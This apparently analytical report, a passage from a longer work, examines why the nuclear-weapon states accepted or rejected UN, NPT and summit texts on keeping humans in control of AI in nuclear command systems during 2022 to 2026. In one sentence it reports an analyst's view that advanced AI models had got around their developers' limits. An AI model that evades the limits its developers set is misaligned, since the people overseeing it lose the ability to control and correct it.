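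The comparison makes it unlikely that Britain and France rejected Mexico's resolution out of a general dislike of UN discussions on military AI. Resolution 80/58 led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Britain and France accepted that resolution but rejected Mexico's, which had almost no follow-up.

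The United States opposed both resolutions. On the general resolution, its delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and the Arms Control Association sees the US vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that view. More text on AI's benefits would hardly have removed this concern. The benefits argument may therefore have been the one that three governments with different worries could all sign. This is a guess, but it would explain why the argument is so short.

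### Other possible reasons

Analysts and diplomats have suggested or implied several other motives for the vote. The evidence for them is uneven.

Little evidence suggests that France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution because of its language on disarmament. All NPT parties, including these three, had accepted the phrase about total elimination as the only absolute guarantee in the final document of the 2010 Review Conference. The reminder that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament also matches what the three states wrote in 2022, that such work "does not replace disarmament obligations". In their joint explanation, they objected to several other drafts because of references to the TPNW or claims about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. They also disputed a phrase in one draft about alliances "hastening nuclear decision-making", but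 they raised none of these objections to the AI draft.

The verb "demands" could have bothered the three governments, since it turns a policy they had chosen for themselves into something other states require of them, but none of them mentioned it. There was no separate vote on the paragraph containing the word. That is weak evidence either way, because a government that voted against that paragraph alone would have gone on record against human control of nuclear weapons.

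The same paragraph is also wider in scope than the pledge, which may have mattered more, though the three states did not give scope as their reason for rejecting the draft. By repeating the pledge straight afterwards, they at least showed that they preferred its wording.

The resolution asks governments to publish their policies and report on how they carry them out. The request for reports may have been a motive for voting against, since even voluntary reports could lead to awkward questions about which steps count as critical. The request to publish seems a less likely motive, because in their 2022 paper the three declared themselves "committed to transparency of nuclear policy, doctrine, and budgeting" and encouraged others to follow. However, their record on openness has weakened in a related area. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, notes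 that the United States has released no new figures on its arsenal since 2024, and that France has decided to stop giving even an upper limit for its own. This is only indirect support, because it concerns the size of arsenals rather than the role of AI in them.

RSIS argues that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how nuclear-weapon states should behave, and that those states wanted to prevent this. The Observer Research Foundation likewise names the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's limits. RSIS's explanation best fits the overall pattern. From 2022 to 2025, the United States, Britain and France supported human-control language when they had written it themselves and when the Seoul summit copied it, but opposed a broader version written by a group led by Mexico. However, RSIS infers the motive from the votes. Russia argued openly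 that states with nuclear weapons should lead this discussion, but the other three have not. Their offer in 2022 to have the NPT conference endorse the pledge also suggests that they could accept a role for other states, at least when the wording was their own.

Habit may also have played a part, since the three governments approach drafts about nuclear weapons as a group and with some suspicion. In 2025 all three were among those requesting recorded votes on 15 such drafts, according to Reaching Critical Will's list. They don't oppose every draft on which they request a vote. France and the United States, for example, abstained on Japan's annual disarmament resolution.

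Britain has also opposed a nuclear resolution before while accepting its central point. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Ambassador Riley explained a British vote against a draft on research into the effects of nuclear war. Riley said that Britain had always recognised how devastating such a war could be, and that "this point is not new". So a British vote against a text, including the one on AI, is poor evidence that Britain rejects the principle in it. All three governments say they will keep human control. They rejected a particular statement of that principle, and they have not explained why very well.

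### Britain and France in 2026

Britain and France split with the United States in the vote on resolution 80/58, and again at A Coruña. The Spanish Foreign Ministry lists Britain and France, but not the United States, as endorsers of the text endorsed there. The text does not mention nuclear weapons, so the two governments made no new commitment about them.

At the NPT Review Conference that spring, Britain and France kept to the position they had held since 2022. France had submitted its report, which referred to the pledge, at a preparatory meeting the year before, and Britain submitted one shortly before the conference, according to Strategic Simplicity. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, had called for wording on human control in its paper. Brazil and the New Agenda Coalition, a smaller group that favours disarmament, had done the same. Russia's report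 also contained a statement about human involvement, and the newsletter saw this as a potential area of agreement. But the paragraph on AI was dropped during drafting, so Britain and France never had to accept or refuse a common text.

In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI in general, not only its use in nuclear weapons. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

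Nuclear command is not one of those four subjects. Britain could still raise it in the G20, which includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India, which is outside the NPT. Britain has so far shown no sign of wanting to discuss it with the states that oppose nuclear weapons altogether. Four days after Burnham's statement, the TPNW parties made their own call for human control. Britain and the other nuclear powers were absent, Periódico Zócalo reported.

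## The United States since 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the United States wrote or supported most of the international texts on military AI. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has refused nearly all the new ones, whether or not they mention nuclear weapons. It has not retracted the 2022 pledge, and repeated it in October 2025 when voting with Britain and France against the nuclear resolution. The US law on human control is still in force, but in June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and, apparently, an accompanying written ban on automating nuclear use.

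### The vote against resolution 80/58

The new policy was visible well before the UN votes. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. In February the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House complained that "too many" international efforts had promoted "burdensome" rules or cultural agendas at odds with American values, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* by Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026).

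The delegation took this policy to the First Committee. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, called efforts to control AI through "the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive. It predicted that AI would give commanders a clearer picture of a conflict and increase confidence in arms control agreements, but did not mention nuclear command.

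The United States voted for resolution 79/239 on military AI in 2024 but against its successor, resolution 80/58, in 2025. In its explanation of vote, it argued that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over AI and over American forces. It added that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a "gross violation of national ..." and would stifle innovation. The delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and said it welcomed discussion outside the UN with other countries.

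This argument concerns where the resolution might lead, since the text itself produced little more than the informal meeting in Geneva. The prediction of further steps had some basis, as Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* also interpreted the meeting as preparation for a working group open to all UN members. But a similar effort on autonomous weapons had moved slowly. After Austria brought that subject to the Assembly in 2023, the next two resolutions produced two days of consultations and no new formal process. Even if a working group drafted a treaty, it could not bind the United States without its consent.

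The United States stayed away when states met in Geneva in June 2026, Klare reports, and its objection did not depend on the details of the meeting either. Russia had also voted against the resolution, but it attended and argued against binding rules. Many participants stressed that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons, which is also American policy, so the United States could have attended and supported that principle without accepting any UN authority over AI.

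### Withdrawal from the forums outside the UN

The American offer to talk outside the UN is hard to reconcile with what happened to the two main non-UN forums, the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration.

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the United States declined to endorse the outcome text, although Britain and France endorsed it. The United States does not appear to have given a public reason, and Waldersee's report for Reuters quotes no American official. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the summit process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before, but she did not say whether the United States was one of them.

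Outside analysts offer two compatible explanations, neither of which involves nuclear weapons. Before the summit, Just Security predicted a passive American role because of a wider change in policy, citing a new National Defense Strategy in which the Pentagon dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, put more weight on strained relations between the United States and Europe. They note that the American delegation was substantially smaller than the one sent to Seoul in 2024.

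The text's content was probably not much of an obstacle. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, thorough testing and training. Four months later, Trump ordered much the same in his own memorandum on military AI. The text omitted the nuclear clause from Seoul, and RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they use their arsenals. If American officials had mainly worried about that clause, its absence should have made the text easier to endorse.

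The Political Declaration is a stronger test of the offer to talk elsewhere, because it was an American project outside the UN. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that in March 2024 American officials were planning a second global conference for the following year, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal helping to lead the work. Just Security writes that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn refer in the past tense to its work helping other countries build expertise, and suggest that REAIM take over some of that work.

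The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn the declaration. Grantland and colleagues cited its page on the State Department website in April 2026, in a student paper commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute. There is no sign of new endorsements since January 2025. The declaration's inactivity did little to weaken human-control language, because the United States had already cut the nuclear sentence from the text in 2023. But the 54 or more governments that endorsed the declaration lost a place to work out what "human responsibility" requires in practice, and the United States lost the forum that best fitted its stated preference.

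### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

AI in NC3 was clearly not a priority for the United States at the NPT conference in the spring of 2026. In the opening American statement, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw concentrated on China's growing arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020, and the delegation's other main concern was Iran. The Arms Control Association's account of the four-week conference contains no American remark on AI in NC3, though a news report could have omitted a short comment in a committee session.

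On 21 May the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement encouraging all five nuclear-weapon states to hold talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". Human control was among the measures they listed in 2022, so they could have cited it again. The Arms Control Association also reports that the five worked together to remove commitments to specific steps to reduce the number and role of their weapons. It does not say whether the five, or the United States alone, had the AI paragraph removed.

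### Human control in American law and policy

The main legal text is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed a few weeks before leaving office. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and human action to carry out the president's decisions, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. The advocacy group Encode, in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, calls the section the first US policy on AI in NC3 and notes that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode helped develop the section, so it has a reason to stress the section's importance. The section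 is a statement of policy that uses "should", and it creates no penalties or inspections.

The executive branch had a firmer rule for a time. In October 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 together with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). According to SecurityWeek, the framework banned certain uses of AI, including any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

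On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier one "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, since Biden's officials wrote the framework to meet a requirement of his memorandum. Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so the published ban ended without a published replacement.

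This does not mean that the United States now permits automated launch. Trump ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days, and nuclear rules would naturally go there. He also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by the same early September deadline. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It also accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

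Analysts disagree on how permissive the new approach is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* emphasises faster adoption and the removal of Biden's restrictions. Klare sees a more cautious approach than in 2025, with new testing requirements, partly because advanced models had got around their developers' limits. The memorandum fits both descriptions, but its public text expresses neither caution nor permission on nuclear weapons.

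The Pentagon's AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, makes current law more important. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic tried to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. If suppliers can't add their own limits, the remaining ones come from Congress and the executive branch. These limits matter for nuclear weapons too, because Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, already considers AI integral to its mission.

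Congress may add a stricter limit. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The wider set of rules, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, came largely from a Democratic bill. A bipartisan group had sought the nuclear provision since 2023.

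The ban would cover less than the 2022 pledge because it protects the decision but not the information behind it. The committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI in nuclear targeting. But a legal ban would be much stronger than a pledge, which a president can abandon. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

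### What the United States objects to

The pattern of American decisions across different texts is more informative than any single vote:

| Text | Setting | Clause on human control of nuclear weapons | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul text (2024) | Summit | Yes | Endorsed |
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | UN | No | For |
| Paris AI declaration (2025) | Summit | No | Declined |
| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | UN | No | Against |
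| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | UN | Yes | Against |
| A Coruña text (2026) | Summit | No | Declined |

The Biden administration endorsed a text with a nuclear clause, while the Trump administration refused three texts that had no such clause. This is strong evidence that the current US objection is mainly to international texts on AI, not to human control of nuclear weapons. Other votes support this, including the General Assembly's 117 to 2 approval of a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, over strong American objections (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

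The United States has also resisted UN texts on subjects other than AI. In October 2026 it cast the only vote against a First Committee draft on illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported, according to the Japanese news report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (日本時事新聞, 2026). States had adopted earlier versions without a vote from 2022 to 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate explained votes on nuclear drafts in 2025 by citing the cost of a proposed expert group and references to gender and development goals. An American vote against a UN text is therefore weaker evidence of the country's position on the text's subject than it was a few years ago.

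The change of administration explains the American votes on resolution 80/58 and the refusal at A Coruña, but it may have made no difference to the vote on resolution 80/23, the nuclear resolution. Britain and France do not share the American hostility to UN discussions of military AI, yet they also voted against resolution 80/23. The United States might well have done the same under Biden, for the same reasons.

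The White House's position on the Senate ban would help separate the two objections, because a domestic law involves no international body. Support would show that the administration accepts a binding limit on nuclear decisions. Opposition would be harder to interpret, since presidents often resist laws that restrict their authority over the armed forces. If the administration published a replacement for the ban in Biden's framework, that would also be good evidence of continued commitment.

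Abroad, the clearest test of whether the United States still supports the principle of human control would be a short statement by the five nuclear-weapon states that repeated only the 2022 pledge. The United States could sign it without giving the UN any role. Its understandings on human control with China, in 2024 under Biden and in 2026 under Trump, suggest that it can accept such language in direct talks. Refusing to repeat its own pledge would therefore suggest that it had changed its mind about the principle. Another vote against a General Assembly resolution would not be evidence of such a change, because the United States now opposes UN texts on AI that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

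## Russia: opposition to the texts and a statement of its own

Russia has opposed common texts on military AI more consistently than any of the other four nuclear-weapon states. It voted against three General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2024 and 2025. At the NPT Review Conference in May 2026, it objected to wording on human control, which the conference president then removed from the draft. Yet in March 2026 Russia had published its own statement saying that it always ensures human involvement and judgment in matters of nuclear weapons. Its stated reasons for resisting the common texts have some merit, but they are hard to reconcile with one another and with what Russia has done elsewhere.

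### Votes and absences

Russia voted against resolution 80/23 on nuclear command and also against resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, which cover military AI in general, so its objections go beyond the nuclear wording.

Russia's absence from the other forums is weaker evidence of its views on human-control language. REAIM's organisers had excluded Russia from the Seoul summit, where governments agreed on a nuclear clause. Russia has not endorsed the A Coruña text or the final Political Declaration, but neither contains such a clause. It also had little reason to join the Declaration, an American project, during the war in Ukraine, whatever it thought of the contents.

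In May 2024, a US official said publicly that Washington would welcome China and Russia making the 2022 pledge too. China accepted narrower wording that November. Russia published nothing comparable until March 2026, 22 months after the US statement. It may have disagreed with the pledge, or it may not have wanted to answer a request from Washington.

### The explanation of vote on resolution 80/23

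Russia explained its position on 30 October 2025, the day before the First Committee voted on the Mexican draft. According to the UN's automatic transcript, its delegate called it "counterproductive" to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the broader subject of strategic stability, roughly a balance in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. The delegate said the two should be discussed together, and "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential", because the issues are extremely sensitive.

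The delegate also called the initiative "clearly premature", arguing that governments had not agreed on what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. The delegate added that the sponsors were prejudging the results of complex international discussions on military AI, which were still far from producing anything tangible. Russia urged other delegations to vote against the draft, but only seven did so in the committee.

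Russia questioned whether the Assembly should adopt such a text at all. This objection was more substantial than that of the United States, Britain and France, who complained in their joint explanation only that the draft neglected the benefits of AI. But the three Western governments also repeated their pledge to keep human control, while the Russian delegate said nothing about Russia's practice.

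### The national report of March 2026

Russia filled that gap in its national report to the NPT Review Conference. Nikolai Sokov, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), dates the advance version to 2 March 2026. The NPT parties agreed in 2010 that all of them should submit such reports.

Strategic Simplicity quotes a passage in which Russia cites its military doctrine and its basic principles on nuclear deterrence, under which the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia says it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", and that it does so "on an ongoing basis" with strict control by its top military and political leaders. It adds that this approach "remains an absolute constant" as technology advances.

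"The field of nuclear weapons" could cover early warning, communications and the handling of the weapons as well as the decision to use them, but the word "decisive" narrows the statement. If a program mistook sunlight on clouds for incoming missiles, no analyst checked the image, and the Russian president ordered a strike because of it, Russia could still say that human involvement was decisive, since the president gave the order. The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France would also have required a person to take part in identifying the missiles, if that step counts as critical to informing the decision.

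The quoted passage does not name AI, but "technological progress" makes little sense here unless it includes AI, and Strategic Simplicity reads it that way. Russia also describes what it does now without promising other states anything. Calling the approach a constant implies that it will continue, but the passage describes no specific practice that outsiders could ask about.

Even so, the statement partly meets a request that Russia had voted against. Three months earlier, in resolution 80/23, the Assembly had urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control if they had not already done so. Russia then put such a policy in writing, but it falls short of the Assembly's request because the passage contains no assurance that an AI system will never start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

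No evidence shows that the resolution prompted the passage. But most of the report repeats older Russian policy documents, and the newsletter's author had not seen this line in any of them, so Moscow seems to have added it deliberately, though it did little to publicise it. When the conference opened, Andrey Belousov (2026), an ambassador-at-large, referred delegates to the national report for other reasons in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* and did not mention AI. He did not mention it in a speech on disarmament on 5 May either.

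### The human-control wording in the NPT drafts

The conference president, Do Hung Viet, circulated five versions of the outcome document. The wording on human control appeared in the first version but was gone by the fourth.

| Version | Date | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 May | Called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times |
| First revision | 13 May | Added the risks of emerging technologies, naming AI |
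| Second revision | 17 May | Called for "full and effective" human control at all times and for reducing the risks of AI |
| Third revision | 21 May | Removed human control and referred only to discussions on emerging technologies |
| Final draft | 22 May | No wording on human control |

Many states supported the sentence in the first draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted to add that nuclear-weapon states must always keep effective human control over decisions to use the weapons. Several also thought the draft included too little about AI in nuclear command systems.

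Viet accepted part of this. A week later he added a reference in paragraph 60 to "risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The second revision, as Elbahtimy quotes it in *One Day To Go*, called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", which was milder than the Assembly's demand in resolution 80/23.

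*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea as backing some version of human-control language. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary.

The third revision appeared early on 21 May, the day before the conference ended. Viet had replaced the wording on human control with "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", one item in a longer list of ways to reduce risk. The new phrase mentions neither people nor AI. It also puts benefits next to risks, the kind of balance the United States, Britain and France had found missing from the Mexican resolution.

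Accounts differ slightly on when the deletion happened. Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) lists language on AI in nuclear command among the items dropped from the final draft of 22 May. Elbahtimy had reported the removal of the reference to human control a day earlier, quoting both the old wording and the new. Both accounts may be right if Viet first replaced the specific wording with a general phrase and then dropped that phrase too. The conference adopted nothing, mainly because of a dispute over Iran, so the wording would have failed even if it had stayed in.

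### Did Russia act alone?

Tariq Rauf, who had compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph for diplomats in Vienna, writes that Russia "alone had opposed" the AI language in earlier drafts. He also says that Russia insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless", which suggests that its diplomats offered a weaker version before the passage was cut. Sethi and Samudra also name only Russia as an objector.

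The consensus rule also makes this account plausible, because one determined opponent could keep language out of the text. Russia seems to have used that power on other subjects too. In the final round, Viet dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and another on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association cautiously attributes both deletions to Russian objections.

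The other four nuclear-weapon states also had less reason to object. The United States, Britain and France had asked the previous Review Conference to endorse their own pledge. China had agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the conference, Sokov predicted that the five would split, with the Western powers on one side and Russia and China on the other.

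Sethi and Samudra nevertheless hold the nuclear-armed states responsible as a group. They point out that Mexico's resolution had already pressed these states to keep human control, and argue that refusing even a softer sentence months later shows they want to keep the question open "as a bargaining chip for future negotiations". The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* gives some support to the idea of joint responsibility, reporting that the five "methodically forced the removal" of passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations.

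But those passages were about disarmament. Human-control language would not have required any state to give up warheads, so the five states' cooperation on disarmament does not show that they cooperated on human control. The bargaining-chip theory also has a weakness, because a government can trade a concession only if others believe it might withhold it. By May 2026, all five had said publicly that people make the decision to use their nuclear weapons. They could still bargain over broader wording, for example on early warning, but Sethi and Samudra cite no sign of this.

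The Arms Control Association's reports on the second and third weeks describe many objections by individual nuclear powers. France rejected references to the TPNW, the United States disputed the paragraphs on nuclear testing, and China disliked a call to widen arms control talks. The reports mention no objection to human control by any of the five, but this is only weak evidence that the other four accepted it, because Russia's objection is missing too.

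The decisive bargaining probably took place in private. By Tuesday of the last week, some parties had asked for the meeting to be closed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026), and the group's observers had to stop their report at paragraph 14 of the draft. The reference to AI was in paragraph 60 of the first revision, so observers probably missed the line-by-line discussion of the passage in the second revision, including anything the other nuclear powers said for or against it.

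Most likely, Russia was the only state to oppose the wording openly, and the United States, Britain, France and China did not defend it. None of the published accounts describes any of the four doing so. The three Western governments did intervene together on 21 May, the day the third revision appeared, but to call for talks among the five. They could have asked Viet to restore a principle they had proposed in 2022. If they had, Russia would have had to explain to a large majority why it could not accept in a common text what it had written in its own report.

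### The argument for talks among nuclear powers

Russia has reasonable grounds for its view that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter first. Only they operate nuclear command systems and know how much of the work is already automatic. Australia, which supported the Mexican resolution, told the same meeting that the nuclear-weapon states are "ultimately responsible for managing these risks" and must be part of any future discussion. Secrecy is another reason, since a frank account of where a state relies on software could help an enemy attack it.

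States without nuclear weapons can reply that a nuclear war started by mistake would harm them too. Their votes for resolution 80/23 also took nothing away from the nuclear powers, because the resolution neither created new negotiations nor prevented talks elsewhere.

Russia has largely ruled out the talks it says should come first. The five nuclear-weapon states have held a regular dialogue since 2007. According to Strategic Simplicity, Russia makes clear in its national report that it will not work on reducing nuclear risks through that group, because such measures depend on the wider security situation and cannot achieve anything at present. Sokov also describes Russia as reluctant to discuss the subject in more depth among the five.

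Belousov (2026) explained Russia's reasoning on 5 May in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He blamed the West for the "deplorable" state of relations among the nuclear powers and said that unless these powers first remove the root causes of their conflicts, "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable".

Russia could answer that it has rejected only narrow work on risk. It might still accept AI as one topic in a broad negotiation on strategic stability once relations improve, which would match its October 2025 call for an integrated discussion. That position is consistent, but states would have to wait indefinitely for the negotiation while militaries continue to add AI to their command systems.

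Russia's conduct also weakens the claim that small measures are pointless while relations are bad. The same national report lists measures Russia will continue, including notifications, direct communication lines and an arrangement not to keep missiles aimed at other states. None of these depends on first resolving the war in Ukraine or the dispute over NATO. They are useful because the governments distrust one another, and a shared promise to have people check warnings of an attack would be useful for the same reason.

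In January 2022 the leaders of the five declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Belousov said that Russia had initiated that statement and called on all the signatories to remain committed to it. A government that wanted the nuclear powers to go first on AI could use the statement as a model and propose one sentence on human control, without settling any other question of strategic stability.

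Russia's phrase "states possessing nuclear weapons potential" seems to include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which do not take part in the dialogue among the other five nuclear-armed states. All nine sit in the General Assembly, but Russia told the Assembly it was acting too early.

### The argument that a text is premature

Russia is right that governments have not agreed on definitions. Because resolution 80/23 leaves its main terms undefined, a state could claim to comply while letting software do nearly everything before the final order. Vague commitments can also lead to accusations that nobody can settle, particularly when the equipment is secret.

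The missing definition of AI matters less than the unclear meaning of human control. The Assembly's main demand covers all nuclear command systems, with or without AI, so a state can apply it without deciding whether a particular program counts as AI. The state cannot as easily avoid deciding what human control means. But the Assembly also called on states to develop common understandings, which is the work that Russia says is missing. Russia could have supported that paragraph and reserved its position on the rest.

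In March 2026 Russia itself used the phrase "decisive human involvement and judgment" without defining it, at least in the quoted passage. It evidently thinks a government can say something meaningful before everyone agrees on terms. Russia might reply that a national statement only has to make sense to the state that issues it, whereas nearly 200 governments would read a common text in different ways. That distinction is fair, but it is a reason to word a common text more carefully rather than to have none.

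The complaint about prejudging other discussions is weaker. Much of the UN's recent work on military AI came from resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, and Russia voted against both. It was asking the nuclear resolution's sponsors to wait for the results of a process it had opposed, although it later attended the talks in Geneva. Those talks were also about military AI in general, and states could continue them without settling who should control nuclear weapons.

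In the same speech of October 2025, Russia also objected to a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a group of experts to study how inspectors could verify nuclear disarmament. Russia argued that such technical work should not begin until states knew the terms of a future disarmament treaty, and said it would give no weight to the group's findings. This is nearly the opposite of its argument on AI, where it wanted states to agree on concepts before making any political commitment. The two positions are compatible only if states settle everything together in one large negotiation, and Russia says the conditions for serious disarmament steps do not yet exist.

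### The argument that a text is unnecessary

Russia argued in October that nobody yet knew what human control meant, but at the Review Conference in May it argued that the reference was unnecessary. It may have meant that Russia and the other nuclear powers already keep people in control, so the conference would only be restating existing practice. Its description of human involvement as an "absolute constant" fits this reading, which would also explain how Russia could publish its own statement in March and reject a similar one two months later.

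But documents of this kind consist largely of things that states already accept. On 18 May, delegates discussing the second revision considered a paragraph reaffirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the Russian delegate found it acceptable because of its content and significance. The five leaders had declared the same thing four years earlier, so Russia did not regard repetition as a fault in that case. Viet then moved the sentence from the preamble to the first operative paragraph and, in the same revision, removed the reference to human control.

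The nuclear-weapon states' own descriptions of human control differ in scope. If all of them had accepted a common sentence with the words "at all times", other parties could also have asked at the next conference how each state applied those words. Without a common sentence, Russia can revise the wording in its national report whenever it likes, and other governments have no text that Moscow has agreed to.

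Those words may have been the real difficulty. Throughout the conference Russia insisted that states should not separate steps on nuclear weapons from the strategic situation, and it joined France in objecting to more urgent language on disarmament for that reason. A duty to keep human control "at all times" applies in a crisis as much as in peacetime, whatever NATO does. Russia has not given this as its reason, but it would explain both the October vote and the May objection better than the claims that a text was premature and then unnecessary.

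Another possible motive is Russia's dislike of transparency. In its national report, Russia warns that more transparency does not automatically reduce risk and could increase it. This might explain why Russia opposed resolution 80/23, in which the Assembly asks governments to publish policies and report on what they do. It explains Russia's opposition to the NPT wording less convincingly, since no published account of that passage mentions a duty to report.

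## China: agreement with Washington, distance from multilateral texts

China abstained on resolution 80/23, while the other four nuclear-weapon states voted against it. A year earlier, President Xi Jinping had agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet China has not accepted wording on the subject in any of the four multilateral settings where governments discuss it. It seems willing to promise that people will make the final decision, but reluctant to let other governments write rules for the systems around that decision.

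### China's choices, text by text

| Text | Setting | What people should control | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague text (2023) | Summit | No nuclear clause | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration (2023) | US-led | No nuclear clause | Not endorsed |
| Seoul text (2024) | Summit | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Declined |
| Xi-Biden statement (2024) | Bilateral | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
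| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | UN | No nuclear clause | For or absent |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | UN | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Abstained |
| A Coruña text (2026) | Summit | No nuclear clause | Declined |
| Xi-Trump talks (2026) | Bilateral | AI, or military decisions made with it | Agreed, but accounts differ |

China and the United States both endorsed the first REAIM text, in The Hague, according to RSIS. Waldersee seems to contradict this in the Reuters report on A Coruña, writing that about 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits. But only the Seoul document has that title, so Waldersee probably combines the two summits. RSIS is the better source here because it lists the endorsements for each summit separately.

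China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which included a nuclear clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House had already disclosed that China would not commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Experts told the outlet that Beijing had signalled to the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements about this.

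China did not endorse the A Coruña text, which had no nuclear clause, and this suggests that such a clause was not its only obstacle. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. He presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI and urged prudence, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China may have disliked the text's request that states share information about how they oversee military AI, though the request applied only where national security allowed it.

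### The agreement between Xi and Biden

Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, about two months after the Seoul summit. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government disputed the sentence when the UN General Assembly quoted it in resolution 80/23.

The sentence China agreed on with Washington covers less than the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France, because it leaves out the steps that inform and execute a decision. A government could automate everything from the first warning to the list of possible responses, as well as the transmission of the order, and still keep its promise to have a person decide.

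This matters for China because it is modernising the equipment that the sentence leaves out. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a white paper setting out official policy, says the country is improving its strategic early warning, command and control, and capacity for rapid response. It does not say whether AI is involved.

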